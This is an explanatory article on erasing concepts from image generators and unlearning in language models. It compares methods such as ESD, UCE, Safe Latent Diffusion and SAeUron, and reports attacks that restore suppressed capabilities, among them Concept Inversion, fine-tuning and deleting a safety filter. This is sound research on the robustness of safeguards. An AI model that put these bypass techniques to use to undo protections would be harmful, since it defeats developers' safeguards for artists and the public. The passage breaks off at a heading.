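# How well suppression of unwanted AI behavior holds up against attempts to restore it

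## What it means to hide a capability rather than remove it

AI developers often want a finished model to stop doing something, such as drawing in a living artist's style or explaining how to grow a pathogen. They can train the model further, edit it, or steer it while it runs, which usually stops the unwanted output. The model may have lost the ability, or it may only have stopped showing it. Researchers try to find out which by attacking the model and seeing whether the behavior returns.

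Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, is a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) devised a way to retrain it so that it stops drawing a chosen thing. They wrote that the method removes the concept permanently and that nobody can circumvent it, even with access to the model's weights. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested the method on churches in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Before the retraining, an image classifier recognized a church in 79.6 percent of the pictures the model drew when asked for one. After the retraining, it recognized one in 0.8 percent. When they replaced the word "church" with a specially computed input, without altering the retrained model, the figure rose to 87.4 percent.

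The edit seems to have cut the link between the word and the ability but left the ability in place. This interpretation needs an argument, which depends on how such a model works.

### How a text-to-image model works

A neural network's weights are the stored numbers that determine how it processes any input. Training sets these weights, and fine-tuning adjusts them through further training on new examples. Activations are the numbers the network computes while turning a particular input into an output, and they last only as long as that computation. A developer can suppress a behavior by changing the weights, in which case the suppression is included in every copy of the model. Inference-time suppression instead acts while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

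Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. It is old by now, but researchers still test on it; *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports results for version 1.4 next to version 3. Training begins with captioned pictures. One network, the autoencoder, compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers called a latent. The training program adds random noise to the latent, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot, and a second network, the denoiser, has to work out what noise went in. Training pushes down the average of

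‖n − ε(z, c, t)‖²

where n is the noise the program really added, z the noisy latent, c the caption, t the noise level, and ε(z, c, t) the denoiser's prediction.

To make a new picture, the program runs this process in reverse, starting from a latent of pure noise. It uses the denoiser to predict the noise, subtracts part of that noise, and repeats, typically for dozens of steps. The autoencoder then expands the final latent into a picture. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same words.

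The words come in by a separate route. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table that holds a list of numbers for it, its word embedding. A text encoder turns the embeddings into a code for the whole prompt, and the denoiser consults that code through a mechanism called cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each location in the half-finished picture supplies a query (a row of Q), and each token supplies a key and a value (rows of K and V). The product QKᵀ scores how well each token matches each location. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns them into weights that add up to one. Each location then receives an average of the tokens' values, using those weights. An edit that changes only the keys and values for "church" can weaken the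 word's effect on the picture while leaving the rest of the denoiser unchanged, including the parts that draw steeples.

The prompt also gets some amplification. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, the training program blanks out the caption at random some of the time, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation the program computes both predictions and combines them:

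guided prediction = ε(z, t) + α × [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, t)]

The first term is the unconditional prediction, made without the prompt. The bracket is the difference the prompt makes, and α is the guidance scale. At α = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at α = 1 the formula gives the conditional prediction. Above 1 it exaggerates the prompt's influence, so pictures fit the prompt better but vary less. Ho and Salimans write this as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, so their w is α − 1. Flipping the sign of the bracket pushes the picture away from the prompt, and several suppression methods use this.

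### Hiding and removal

Suppression is any change that makes a model stop showing a behavior under ordinary use. It has only hidden the capability if the capability is still in the weights. Removal is stronger, because the model no longer holds the information or ability and no attack can reveal it without teaching it again.

A model's ordinary outputs don't show whether a capability has been removed or only hidden. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that has supposedly lost the concept of a dog and, when asked for one, draws a tidy picture of something else. People read this as success because an unedited model does much the same when given a string of random letters. But a model that still had the concept and only avoided drawing dogs would also produce such a picture. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes the same argument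 mathematically for language models. The last stage of the model, which turns activations into words, can become insensitive to a secret, so that the output carries almost no information about it. The amount of information left in the activations depends only on the earlier layers and stays above zero. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found hidden capabilities in practice when it examined 12 methods for making image classifiers forget a category. For most of the methods, adjusting activations inside the network largely restored the category.

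Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer an exact criterion for removal. Their subject is unlearning, which is training meant to make a language model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Now imagine a second world where it was 1949 and all the training text reflects that, train a model in each world, and put both through the same unlearning procedure. If the procedure removes the fact, the two sets of weights should not differ in any predictable way. They may still differ through the randomness of training, but the founding date must leave no mark. With Y for the answer, θ for the weights before unlearning and U for the procedure, the condition is

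I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is one bit, and weights that determine the year provide one bit of information about it. If the mutual information is zero, someone with the complete file and unlimited computing power could guess the year no better than chance.

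This standard is strict and fits only facts that nobody could guess. Anyone who knows what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and unlearning the actual date will not change that. It is also impossible to check the condition directly on a real model, because the model was trained on data from only one world.

For concepts and skills, the usual yardstick is a model that never learned them. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, compares against a model retrained without the forget set, the data whose influence the developer wants gone. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls matching that model "untraining" and distinguishes it from unlearning a concept, which would mean matching a model that never trained on any example of the concept. For instance, if a developer withdraws a thousand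 photographs of churches and retrains, the new model has no trace of those photographs, but it will have learned churches from the remaining ones.

Some researchers draw the line between hiding and removing a capability differently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) calls a capability concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and erased if none can, even if light fine-tuning could restore some of it. By that definition, RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs a model's activations on dangerous topics, erases capabilities. Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88 percent of the original accuracy by fine-tuning models treated with RMU and other methods, and they say RMU mostly hides capabilities. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds a category between suppressed behavior and true forgetting for models whose internal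 traces of the data have weakened but not vanished. Little of this disagreement is about facts. Someone who can only send prompts cannot restore a capability that requires fine-tuning, but someone with the weights easily can, so the choice of definition depends largely on which attacker one has in mind.

### What an adversary can reach

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) borrows three terms from software testing. Black-box access lets a person send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as embeddings or activations. White-box access is full access to the model, including the ability to fine-tune it. These terms combine what a person can see with what a person can change, and the ability to change the model matters more for recovering a hidden capability.

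| What the adversary can choose | Model served by a company | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Input embeddings, including ones that match no word | Rarely | Yes |
| Starting noise and activations | Rarely; image-editing tools give some indirect control of the noise | Yes |
| The weights | Only through a fine-tuning service or a leak | Yes |

Publishing a model's weights gives users everything listed in the table. It also defeats most inference-time suppression without an attack, because users run the program themselves and can skip the suppressing step.

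For served models, the boundaries are less firm than the table suggests, because an attacker can work out an input on a public model and then send it to the closed one. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) include this case in *M-ErasureBench*, a set of tests for concept erasure. They learn an embedding on the standard version of an image model and transfer it to the edited version, whose weights the attacker never sees. They test embeddings and starting noise because real users supply both, through tools that personalize a generator or edit an existing picture.

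Testing a served model only with prompts can also underestimate how badly it can behave. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, so a search through prompts gives only a lower bound. They found that the success of some attacks on activations and weights correlates with the success of prompt attacks that the defenses had not trained against. An evaluator inside the company can use these stronger attacks to estimate what outsiders may eventually find.

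Experimenters also grant and withhold access for reasons that have little to do with realistic attackers. Pham and colleagues assumed an adversary who has the edited model's weights and example pictures of the suppressed concept but may not modify the weights, although a real attacker could. The restriction exists because fine-tuning on enough pictures of churches, for example, would easily bring churches back, without showing whether the edited model could still draw them.

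### Revealing or re-teaching

The same worry applies, less obviously, to the attack that Pham and colleagues did use. They adapted Textual Inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues presented in *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022). It keeps the network frozen and adjusts a single word embedding until prompts containing it reproduce a handful of sample pictures. Gal and colleagues built it to make a generator draw things it had no word for, such as a user's own mug, from three to five photographs. So an embedding that yields churches does not by itself prove that the concept "church" was still in the model, because the sample pictures may have supplied it.

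Pham and colleagues ran two checks. They tried Textual Inversion on four film characters, two of whom (Sonic and Miles Morales) appear often in a public collection of training images, while Gwen Stacy appears rarely and Spider-Man 2099 not at all. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving zeros out of the training data for one. In both cases the technique worked much worse for what the model had not learned. This favors hiding as the explanation for the church, but the evidence is sample pictures without success rates, and the difference is one of degree. A network trained on images of towers, arched windows and gravestones might produce a passable church even if no churches were in its training data. The decisive control would be a Stable Diffusion model trained on everything except churches, but retraining a model of that size is expensive.

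The less information an attack supplies about the suppressed material, the more strongly its success suggests that the model still had the capability. An ordinary prompt contains almost no information about what a church looks like, so if one succeeds, the ability was there. A learned embedding contains somewhat more. Weng and colleagues also start the generator from noise computed backwards from a picture of the concept, and they acknowledge that such noise inherently preserves information about it. Lu and colleagues give the edited model a picture that the unedited model has already begun. Fine-tuning on the suppressed material can supply all of it, while benign fine-tuning, on data unrelated to the suppressed behavior, supplies none.

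Hints in a prompt can also teach a model an ability rather than uncover a hidden one. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), researchers made language models unlearn well-known algorithms and then asked for them again with hints. On one task, reversing a text transformation used in file compression, unlearned versions of a small model succeeded 37.5 percent of the time with detailed hints, compared with 0.8 percent for the original model with the same hints. Because the original model hardly ever succeeded, the hints probably didn't uncover an ability it already had. Without this comparison, the 37.5 percent would have looked like recovery.

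One common way to test whether a capability was hidden or removed is to measure how quickly further training restores it. If a lost fact returns after a few steps, the model may have retained it all along. Deeb and Roger object that a number of steps means little without a baseline, because a model may also learn a new fact quickly. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) provides a baseline by comparing facts that a model had learned and then lost with matched facts it had never learned. The lost facts came back faster in every run, with a modest average lead of 0.177 nats (a unit of information). Practice at the same questions with wrong answers gave no such lead, so the model had kept a trace of the facts themselves. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) creates its baseline by repeating a model's training identically except for the forget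 set, the data to be unlearned. According to the paper, suppression alone can also produce poor scores on the forget set and good ones on the retain set, the data on which performance should hold up.

Deeb and Roger's own solution is to split the unlearned facts into two sets. The attacker fine-tunes the model on one set and tests it on the other. Because the facts are independent, the first set cannot teach the model the second, so any facts it recovers from the second must have been in the weights. To check independence, they used made-up people with random birth years and trained a model that had never seen any of them on some of them. It scored at most 31.2 percent on the others in a four-option quiz, where guessing gives 25 percent. The design suits dates and names but is hard to apply to a skill such as programming, or to a visual concept, because learning one part of a skill helps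 with the rest.

All these controls guard against giving an attack too much credit, but a failed attack is harder to interpret, since another might have worked. In one edited image model shown by Lu and colleagues, two methods of searching for inputs failed to retrieve a church, but adding extra noise during generation produced one. Deeb and Roger concede that their test could miss facts that are each hidden in a separate part of the network. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment with a planted secret, in which fifty steps of fine-tuning on related text did not bring the secret back to an edited model. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, still detected the memorized secret perfectly, and a single step of training on the secret itself restored it.

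## How image generators are made to stop producing a concept

How much an attack can restore depends on what the suppression changed. In image generators, suppression is usually called concept erasure, which means changing a generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. In *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey of these methods, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) point out that the methods rest on the assumption that a concept has its own, at least partly separate, place in the model's internal representations, so that a developer can suppress it there without changing the rest.

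The crudest safeguard checks pictures only after they are generated. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that replaced a picture with a black image if it looked unsafe. The code was public, so users could delete the filter. Gandikota and colleagues cite a 2022 tutorial on how to do so in five seconds. Later methods instead change either the computation that produces the picture or the model's weights.

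### Steering the picture while the model runs

A negative prompt is a second prompt that describes what should not appear. The program puts it into the guidance formula where the blank prompt would normally go. With s for the unwanted concept, each denoising step uses

guided prediction = ε(z, s, t) + α × [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, s, t)]

so every step moves the picture toward the user's prompt c and away from s. The weights, the text encoder and the user's own prompt stay as they were.

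Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, considered negative prompts as a safety measure and saw two drawbacks. The picture often changes completely, because the blank-prompt prediction has dropped out of the formula. Users also lose a tool that they rely on for ordinary purposes. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) keeps the blank-prompt prediction and computes three predictions at each step: one with no prompt, one with the user's prompt, and one with a safety text that lists twenty unwanted things, from "hate" to "cruelty". It combines them as

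guided prediction = ε(z, t) + α × [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, t) − γ]

γ = μ × [ε(z, s, t) − ε(z, t)]

Here s is the safety text, and μ gives each number in the latent its own weight. The weight is zero wherever the prediction for the user's prompt exceeds the prediction for the safety text by at least a set threshold. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a maximum of 1. This is meant to correct only the parts of the picture that are heading toward unwanted content. Most settings also keep γ at zero for a warm-up of 7 to 15 steps so that the overall composition can form. A momentum term carries part of each correction into later steps, so corrections build up where they keep pointing in the same direction.

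To test SLD, Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts written by real users, which they named Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P). Only 1.5 percent of the prompts contain toxic language, so blocking toxic words would catch few of them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate images 39 percent of the time, as judged by two automatic detectors. Negative prompting cut this to 18 percent. SLD cut it to 29 percent at its weakest setting and 9 percent at its strongest. The detectors' false alarm rate is also about 9 percent, so most of the images still flagged at the strongest setting may be harmless. In one case, the medium setting put a bikini on a nude figure, and stronger settings changed the bikini into something closer to a dress.

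Schramowski and colleagues say that SLD would be impossible if the model had not learned about inappropriate content in training, because the third prediction comes from that knowledge. They also warn that reversing the direction of the guidance would make the model generate mainly inappropriate pictures.

### Switching off features inside the model

SAeUron, a method from Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, intervenes on activations instead of on the finished noise prediction. It depends on a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a much longer list. Individual activations are often hard to interpret, and the hope is that individual features are easier. For a list of activations x, the sparse autoencoder computes

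f = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec f + b

The matrix W_enc turns the activations x into a longer list of feature values, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. W_dec then uses the remaining values to build x̂, a reconstruction of x. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, which is a fixed pattern of activations, and the feature's value determines how much of that pattern is added. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². Since only k features can be active at once, distinct things tend to get their own features, although nobody labels the features during training.

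Cywiński and Deja trained one sparse autoencoder for objects and one for styles, each on the output of a single cross-attention block in Stable Diffusion 1.5. That output is a 16-by-16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each location. To find the features for an object such as a butterfly, they took each feature's share of the total feature activity on pictures with butterflies and subtracted its share on pictures without them. Few features scored high, and the method needed an average of 1.9 per object.

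When the model generates an image, the program inserts the sparse autoencoder between two blocks. At every step and location, it computes the features and checks whether a butterfly feature is above its average. If so, the program multiplies that feature by a negative number, which pushes the activations in the opposite direction instead of deleting the feature. It then decodes the result, adds back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and passes it to the next block. The other features, the prompt and the model's original weights stay the same. The extra computation slows generation by about 10 percent.

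How well SAeUron works depends on the features its sparse autoencoder learns. *SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that unsupervised training can spread one concept over several features, which makes it harder to find all of them. Cywiński and Deja also report lower accuracy for concepts that were not in the autoencoder's training data.

Anyone who runs the code can switch off every method described so far and restore the original generator. They can delete the negative prompt, set γ to zero or skip the sparse autoencoder. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, call such inference-time methods trivial to bypass. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which proposes a more orderly sparse autoencoder, also acknowledges that this family of methods does not build the forgetting into the model's parameters.

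### Training the model to avoid its own prediction

Gandikota and colleagues designed Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method behind the missing churches, to get around this problem by changing the weights. They start from the probability that the original model draws a picture x and divide it by a power of the probability that x shows the unwanted concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

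The exponent η sets the strength of the suppression. For example, suppose one picture has a 0.9 probability of showing a church and another has a 0.01 probability. With η = 1, the formula divides the probability of generating the first picture by 0.9 and that of generating the second by 0.01, so the second becomes 90 times more likely relative to the first than it was before.

A diffusion model does not store these probabilities, but its noise predictions carry closely related information. Up to a factor that depends only on the noise level, a noise prediction gives the gradient of the log probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the picture makes it more probable. The derivation therefore takes logarithms and gradients. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / P(x), and P(c) drops out because it does not depend on the picture. This leaves

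∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P_old(x) − η [∇log P_old(x | c) − ∇log P_old(x)]

Replacing each gradient with the matching noise prediction gives the training target:

target = ε_old(z, t) − η [ε_old(z, c, t) − ε_old(z, t)]

The target is the unconditional prediction minus η times the difference that the concept makes. This is the guidance formula with the sign of the bracket flipped. ESD adjusts the weights of a copy of the model until the copy's prediction for the prompt c matches the target.

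Training requires only the concept's name, not pictures of it. The copy being trained starts to generate an image of the concept and stops partway. The frozen original then predicts the noise in this half-finished latent twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt and once without a prompt. The training program combines the two predictions into a target and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the copy's prediction closer to it. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times per concept.

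A single number from the latent shows what the edit does. Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 there without a prompt and 0.8 for "church". With η = 1 the target is

0.2 − 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.4

At a guidance scale of 7.5, which the ESD paper uses for its image-quality tests, the combined prediction before the edit is

0.2 + 7.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.7

and after it

0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.4 − 0.2) = −4.3

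This assumes that the copy matches its target exactly and that its unconditional prediction is still 0.2. The word "church" now pushes the picture away from churches as strongly as it used to push it toward them.

The derivation is about the probability of a picture under any prompt, but the training imposes the result only on the prediction for c. Suppose that some other input, perhaps an embedding that matches no word, also made the original model predict 0.8. The training sets no target for that input. If its prediction stays at 0.8, guidance still produces 4.7, and the model still draws the church. In practice, different prompts share the same weights, so the edit spreads to some of them. But ESD's training target doesn't require the edit to reach every input that leads to a church, so experiments have to measure how far it spreads beyond c.

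How far the erasure spreads depends partly on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, where the prompt's text enters the denoiser. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and barely affects other painters' styles. ESD-u changes all the other weights in the denoiser and also weakens features of Van Gogh's style in other painters' work. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Because ESD-u changes weights that every prompt uses, it may also shift the unconditional prediction, which stayed fixed in the example.

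On the I2P prompts, the original model produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and ESD-u reduced this to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers had retrained it on data filtered to remove explicit images, still produced 417. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83 to 92 percent, but it also increased the loss of accuracy in object pictures from 7 to 34 percent.

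Whole objects were harder to erase. On average across ten classes, a classifier's recognition of the erased object fell from 78.2 to 12.6 percent, while recognition of the other nine fell from 78.2 to 63.2 percent. Recognition of churches fell only from 73.8 to 54.2 percent, and some of the edited pictures still showed churches, but without their crosses. When Pham and colleagues ran their own test of ESD, recognition of churches was already down to 0.8 percent at the start, so the strength of the suppression varies considerably between setups. ESD also doesn't control what appears instead, and according to *All but One* (2023), it tends to turn erased concepts into completely unrelated ones.

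### Rewriting keys and values

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, changes a much smaller part of the model and needs no training. It replaces the two cross-attention matrices that produce the keys and values from the text embeddings. For either one, call the old matrix W_old and the new one W. The method picks the W that minimizes

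Σ ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the concepts to erase. It penalizes any difference between the key or value that a concept's embedding cᵢ produces after the edit and the one that its substitute cᵢ* produced before it. For example, cᵢ could be the embedding of "Kelly McKernan", an artist whose style Stable Diffusion can imitate, and cᵢ* the embedding of "art". The second sum covers the concepts to preserve and penalizes any change in their keys and values. Changing the keys and values for one embedding also changes them for embeddings that overlap with it, and the second sum limits this effect.

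This is a least-squares problem, and its solution is a formula:

W = (Σ W_old cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

A computer can evaluate UCE's formula in under a minute, whereas ESD approaches its target through many small updates. To tone down a concept such as nudity, UCE uses the blank prompt as the substitute. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds on UCE, gives a version of the formula with an extra term that guarantees the second bracket has an inverse.

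UCE leaves everything downstream of the keys and values unchanged, so it is a particularly clear case of redirecting a word. It still did better than ESD-u in the UCE paper's own object test. Recognition of the erased object fell to 2.6 percent on average, while recognition of the other objects stayed at 79.8 percent. UCE could erase about 100 artists from a single model before general image quality suffered, but at 500 the quality collapsed. It reduced nudity by 49 percent, compared with 64 percent for ESD-u.

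### Other ways of changing the weights

Fine-tuning methods generally train the model so that its prediction for the unwanted prompt matches the original model's prediction for some substitute (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). The methods differ in which substitute they use and which weights they change.

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) follows this recipe almost exactly. The developer chooses a broader "anchor" concept, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat, a famous internet cat. Kumari and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from prompts about cats, then rewrote the prompts to mention Grumpy Cat. In one variant, the model learns to predict the same noise for both versions of a prompt. In the other, it trains as usual on pictures of random cats labeled as Grumpy Cat. The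 first variant learned faster and did less harm to similar concepts. The training can change the cross-attention keys and values, all of the denoiser's weights, or only the text embedding. When Kumari and colleagues changed only the embedding, a small spelling mistake in the prompt was enough to make the model generate Grumpy Cat again.

They compared their anchor method with gradient ascent, the most direct approach. Ordinary training lowers a model's error on its examples, while gradient ascent raises the error on pictures of the unwanted concept. With a penalty that keeps the weights near their old values, gradient ascent damaged closely related concepts more than the anchor method did.

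*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures how strongly each location in the picture attends to the tokens that name the concept, then trains the denoiser to shrink those scores toward zero. This takes about 35 steps, or 30 seconds, and a few reference pictures. If the concept has no clear name, Textual Inversion can first be used to learn an embedding for it. Zhang and colleagues reject simply deleting a word from the model's vocabulary, because a learned embedding can still recover the concept. But they define forgetting as the separation of "concept prompts and visual contents", and a model can meet that definition while still being able to draw the concept.

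Selective Amnesia borrows from continual learning, the study of how a network can learn new tasks without losing old ones. It trains the model to produce substitute pictures when given the unwanted prompt, and adds a penalty that protects the model's other abilities.

*MACE* (2024) addresses a problem caused by the text encoder, which mixes information between words. In "a photo of an airplane", the encoding of "photo" contains some information about the airplane, which can be enough to make the model generate one. MACE changes the key matrix so that the surrounding words get the keys they would have if the prompt had said "sky" instead of "airplane". This step doesn't change the keys of "airplane" itself. MACE combines it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices instead of the full weights.

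The task vector method edits all the weights at once. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted concept, then subtracts the original weights from the copy's. The developer treats this difference, the task vector, as the direction in which the model gets better at producing the concept. Subtracting a multiple of it from the original weights should make the model worse at producing the concept. The developer does not specify a substitute for the concept, and how much the edit damages the model's other abilities depends on the size of the multiple.

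Developers can also edit the text encoder. Kim and Qi note that an edited encoder works in any generator built to use the original. But if the weights are public, users can undo the edit by putting the original encoder back.

### How researchers measure success

The standard test is to give the edited model ordinary prompts for the concept and use another program to check whether the concept appears in the pictures. For objects, Gandikota and colleagues generate 500 pictures per class and count how often an image classifier's top prediction is the erased object. For nudity, researchers usually use the I2P prompts and a detector named NudeNet. Pham and colleagues use a celebrity detector for faces. Styles are harder to classify, so for the ESD paper, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by a given artist. Imitations from the unedited model averaged 3.21, slightly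 above real works by similar artists. ESD-x lowered the average to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for SLD and 2.22 for negative prompts.

A second group of tests measures whether the edit damaged the model's other output. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of two large sets of pictures after an image-recognition network has encoded them, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its caption. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, so it can show how much an edit changed the picture generated from the same prompt and starting noise. Researchers also check whether the model still generates unrelated or neighboring concepts correctly.

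A common benchmark named UnlearnCanvas combines both kinds of test, with 20 objects in 50 styles. Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures for the unwanted concept in which a classifier fails to recognize it. In-domain retain accuracy covers the other concepts of the same kind, such as the remaining styles after the loss of one style. Cross-domain retain accuracy covers the other kind, here the objects. Cywiński and Deja give these results, in percent, with the figures for the rival methods taken from the benchmark:

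| Method | Style: unlearned | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object: unlearned | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| Ablating Concepts | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88.5 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 |
| SAeUron | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 |

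UCE looks much more destructive here than in its own paper, where it barely affected other objects. The two tests use different models, prompts and settings, and it is hard to tell which difference matters most. UCE's FID of 182, about three times SAeUron's, also suggests that its pictures are poor. Poor pictures can inflate unlearning accuracy, which counts as a success any picture that the classifier cannot recognize.

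These tests all cover ordinary use, yet several papers drew conclusions about the model's knowledge. The ESD paper described its edited weights as safe to distribute. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues presented weight editing as a way to remove knowledge of unwanted concepts, and as harder to circumvent than a filter. Kumari and colleagues wanted to remove the concept from the weights, but they defined the task as preventing its generation and measured that. In a 2025 survey, Kim and Qi wrote that ESD leaves erased concepts irrecoverable, although Pham and colleagues had recovered them two years earlier and the survey itself has a section on attacks.

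Later papers draw more cautious conclusions. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat the usual measurements as evidence only that a concept is suppressed under the tested prompts. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) adds that researchers evaluating suppression have paid little attention to whether it survives later fine-tuning.

### Newer models

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the 12-billion-parameter Flux still remove noise step by step, but they do it with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Infinity, another recent family, predicts a picture piece by piece, from coarse to fine, instead of removing noise. ESD's target consists of noise predictions, so it has no direct equivalent in Infinity. According to Kumar and colleagues, training-based methods also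 need a lot of compute on models this large. UCE is easier to adapt because it only needs a matrix that processes the text.

Kumar and colleagues tried UCE on four newer models, along with LocoEdit, a similar method that edits only the layers where it locates the concept. They first had to replace the UnlearnCanvas style classifier, because it recognized the right style in at most 6 percent of the unedited models' pictures. With that classifier, an unedited model would have scored at least 94 percent for unlearning. Their replacement, a model that answers questions about images, agreed with human raters on 94.4 percent of the pictures on which the raters agreed.

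The new classifier does not entirely solve the problem. It recognizes the requested style in only 31.8 percent of unedited Flux pictures, so untouched Flux would already score about 68 percent for unlearning styles. UCE scores 67.4 percent on Flux and LocoEdit 66.5, so neither had any measurable effect on style. The object scores are more informative, because the classifier recognizes 95.3 percent of objects in unedited Flux pictures. UCE reaches 87.5 percent unlearning on objects and LocoEdit only 35.8. For nudity on Flux, the detector's count over the I2P prompts falls from 605 to 173 with UCE, to 199 with EraseAnything, a training-based method, and to 335 with LocoEdit. UCE also makes the pictures worse, raising FID from 21.3 to 30.7, compared with 21.8 for EraseAnything. The older approach therefore transfers to newer models unevenly, and hardly at all for styles on Flux.

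Kumar and colleagues' own method, BLOCK, does better on most of these tests, scoring 88.6 percent for styles and 93.2 percent for objects on Flux. It uses a transcoder to replace the layer that passes text information to the rest of the generator. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce a layer's output instead of its own input. BLOCK finds the features that are active for the unwanted words and rewrites their columns in the output matrix so that they produce the output of a blank prompt. The model needs this layer, so a user cannot simply detach the transcoder, and Kumar and colleagues describe the edit as impossible to remove even with full access to the weights. That seems too strong, because the original weights of Flux are public and a user could copy the old layer back in. Even if a developer released only the edited version, the rest of the generator would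 still have the weights it previously used to draw the concept.

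## Searching for an input that brings the concept back

An edited generator that still has the weights for drawing a concept may draw it in response to some input other than its name. Pham and colleagues searched for such inputs with an attack they named Concept Inversion, the adaptation of Textual Inversion that brought back the churches. The attacker adds a made-up word to the edited model's vocabulary, collects example pictures of the erased concept, and looks for the embedding v that minimizes the average of

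‖n − ε_edited(z, v, t)‖²

Here z is the noisy latent of an example picture, and ε_edited is the edited model's noise prediction. This is the same loss used to train the original model, but Concept Inversion minimizes it by changing one word of the caption instead of the weights.

For each object, Pham and colleagues used 30 pictures and 1,000 small adjustments of v, which a single GPU can handle. They then prompted the model with "a photo of a" followed by the new word. Their attacker has the weights and the pictures, and also knows which erasure method the developer used. That knowledge matters for methods that act while the model runs.

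The main test covered ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4. An image classifier recognized the requested object in 77.9 percent of the unedited model's pictures. The table gives the average recognition rates, in percent, for seven methods.

| Method | What it changes | After erasure | After Concept Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Weights | 0.2 | 60.1 |
| UCE | Weights | 2.9 | 59.4 |
| Ablating Concepts | Weights | 0.04 | 45.5 |
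| Forget-Me-Not | Weights | 3.9 | 44.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | Weights | 10.6 | 40.3 |
| Negative prompts | Guidance while running | 28.6 | 76.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Guidance while running | 23.0 | 79.5 |

### Getting past the inference-time methods

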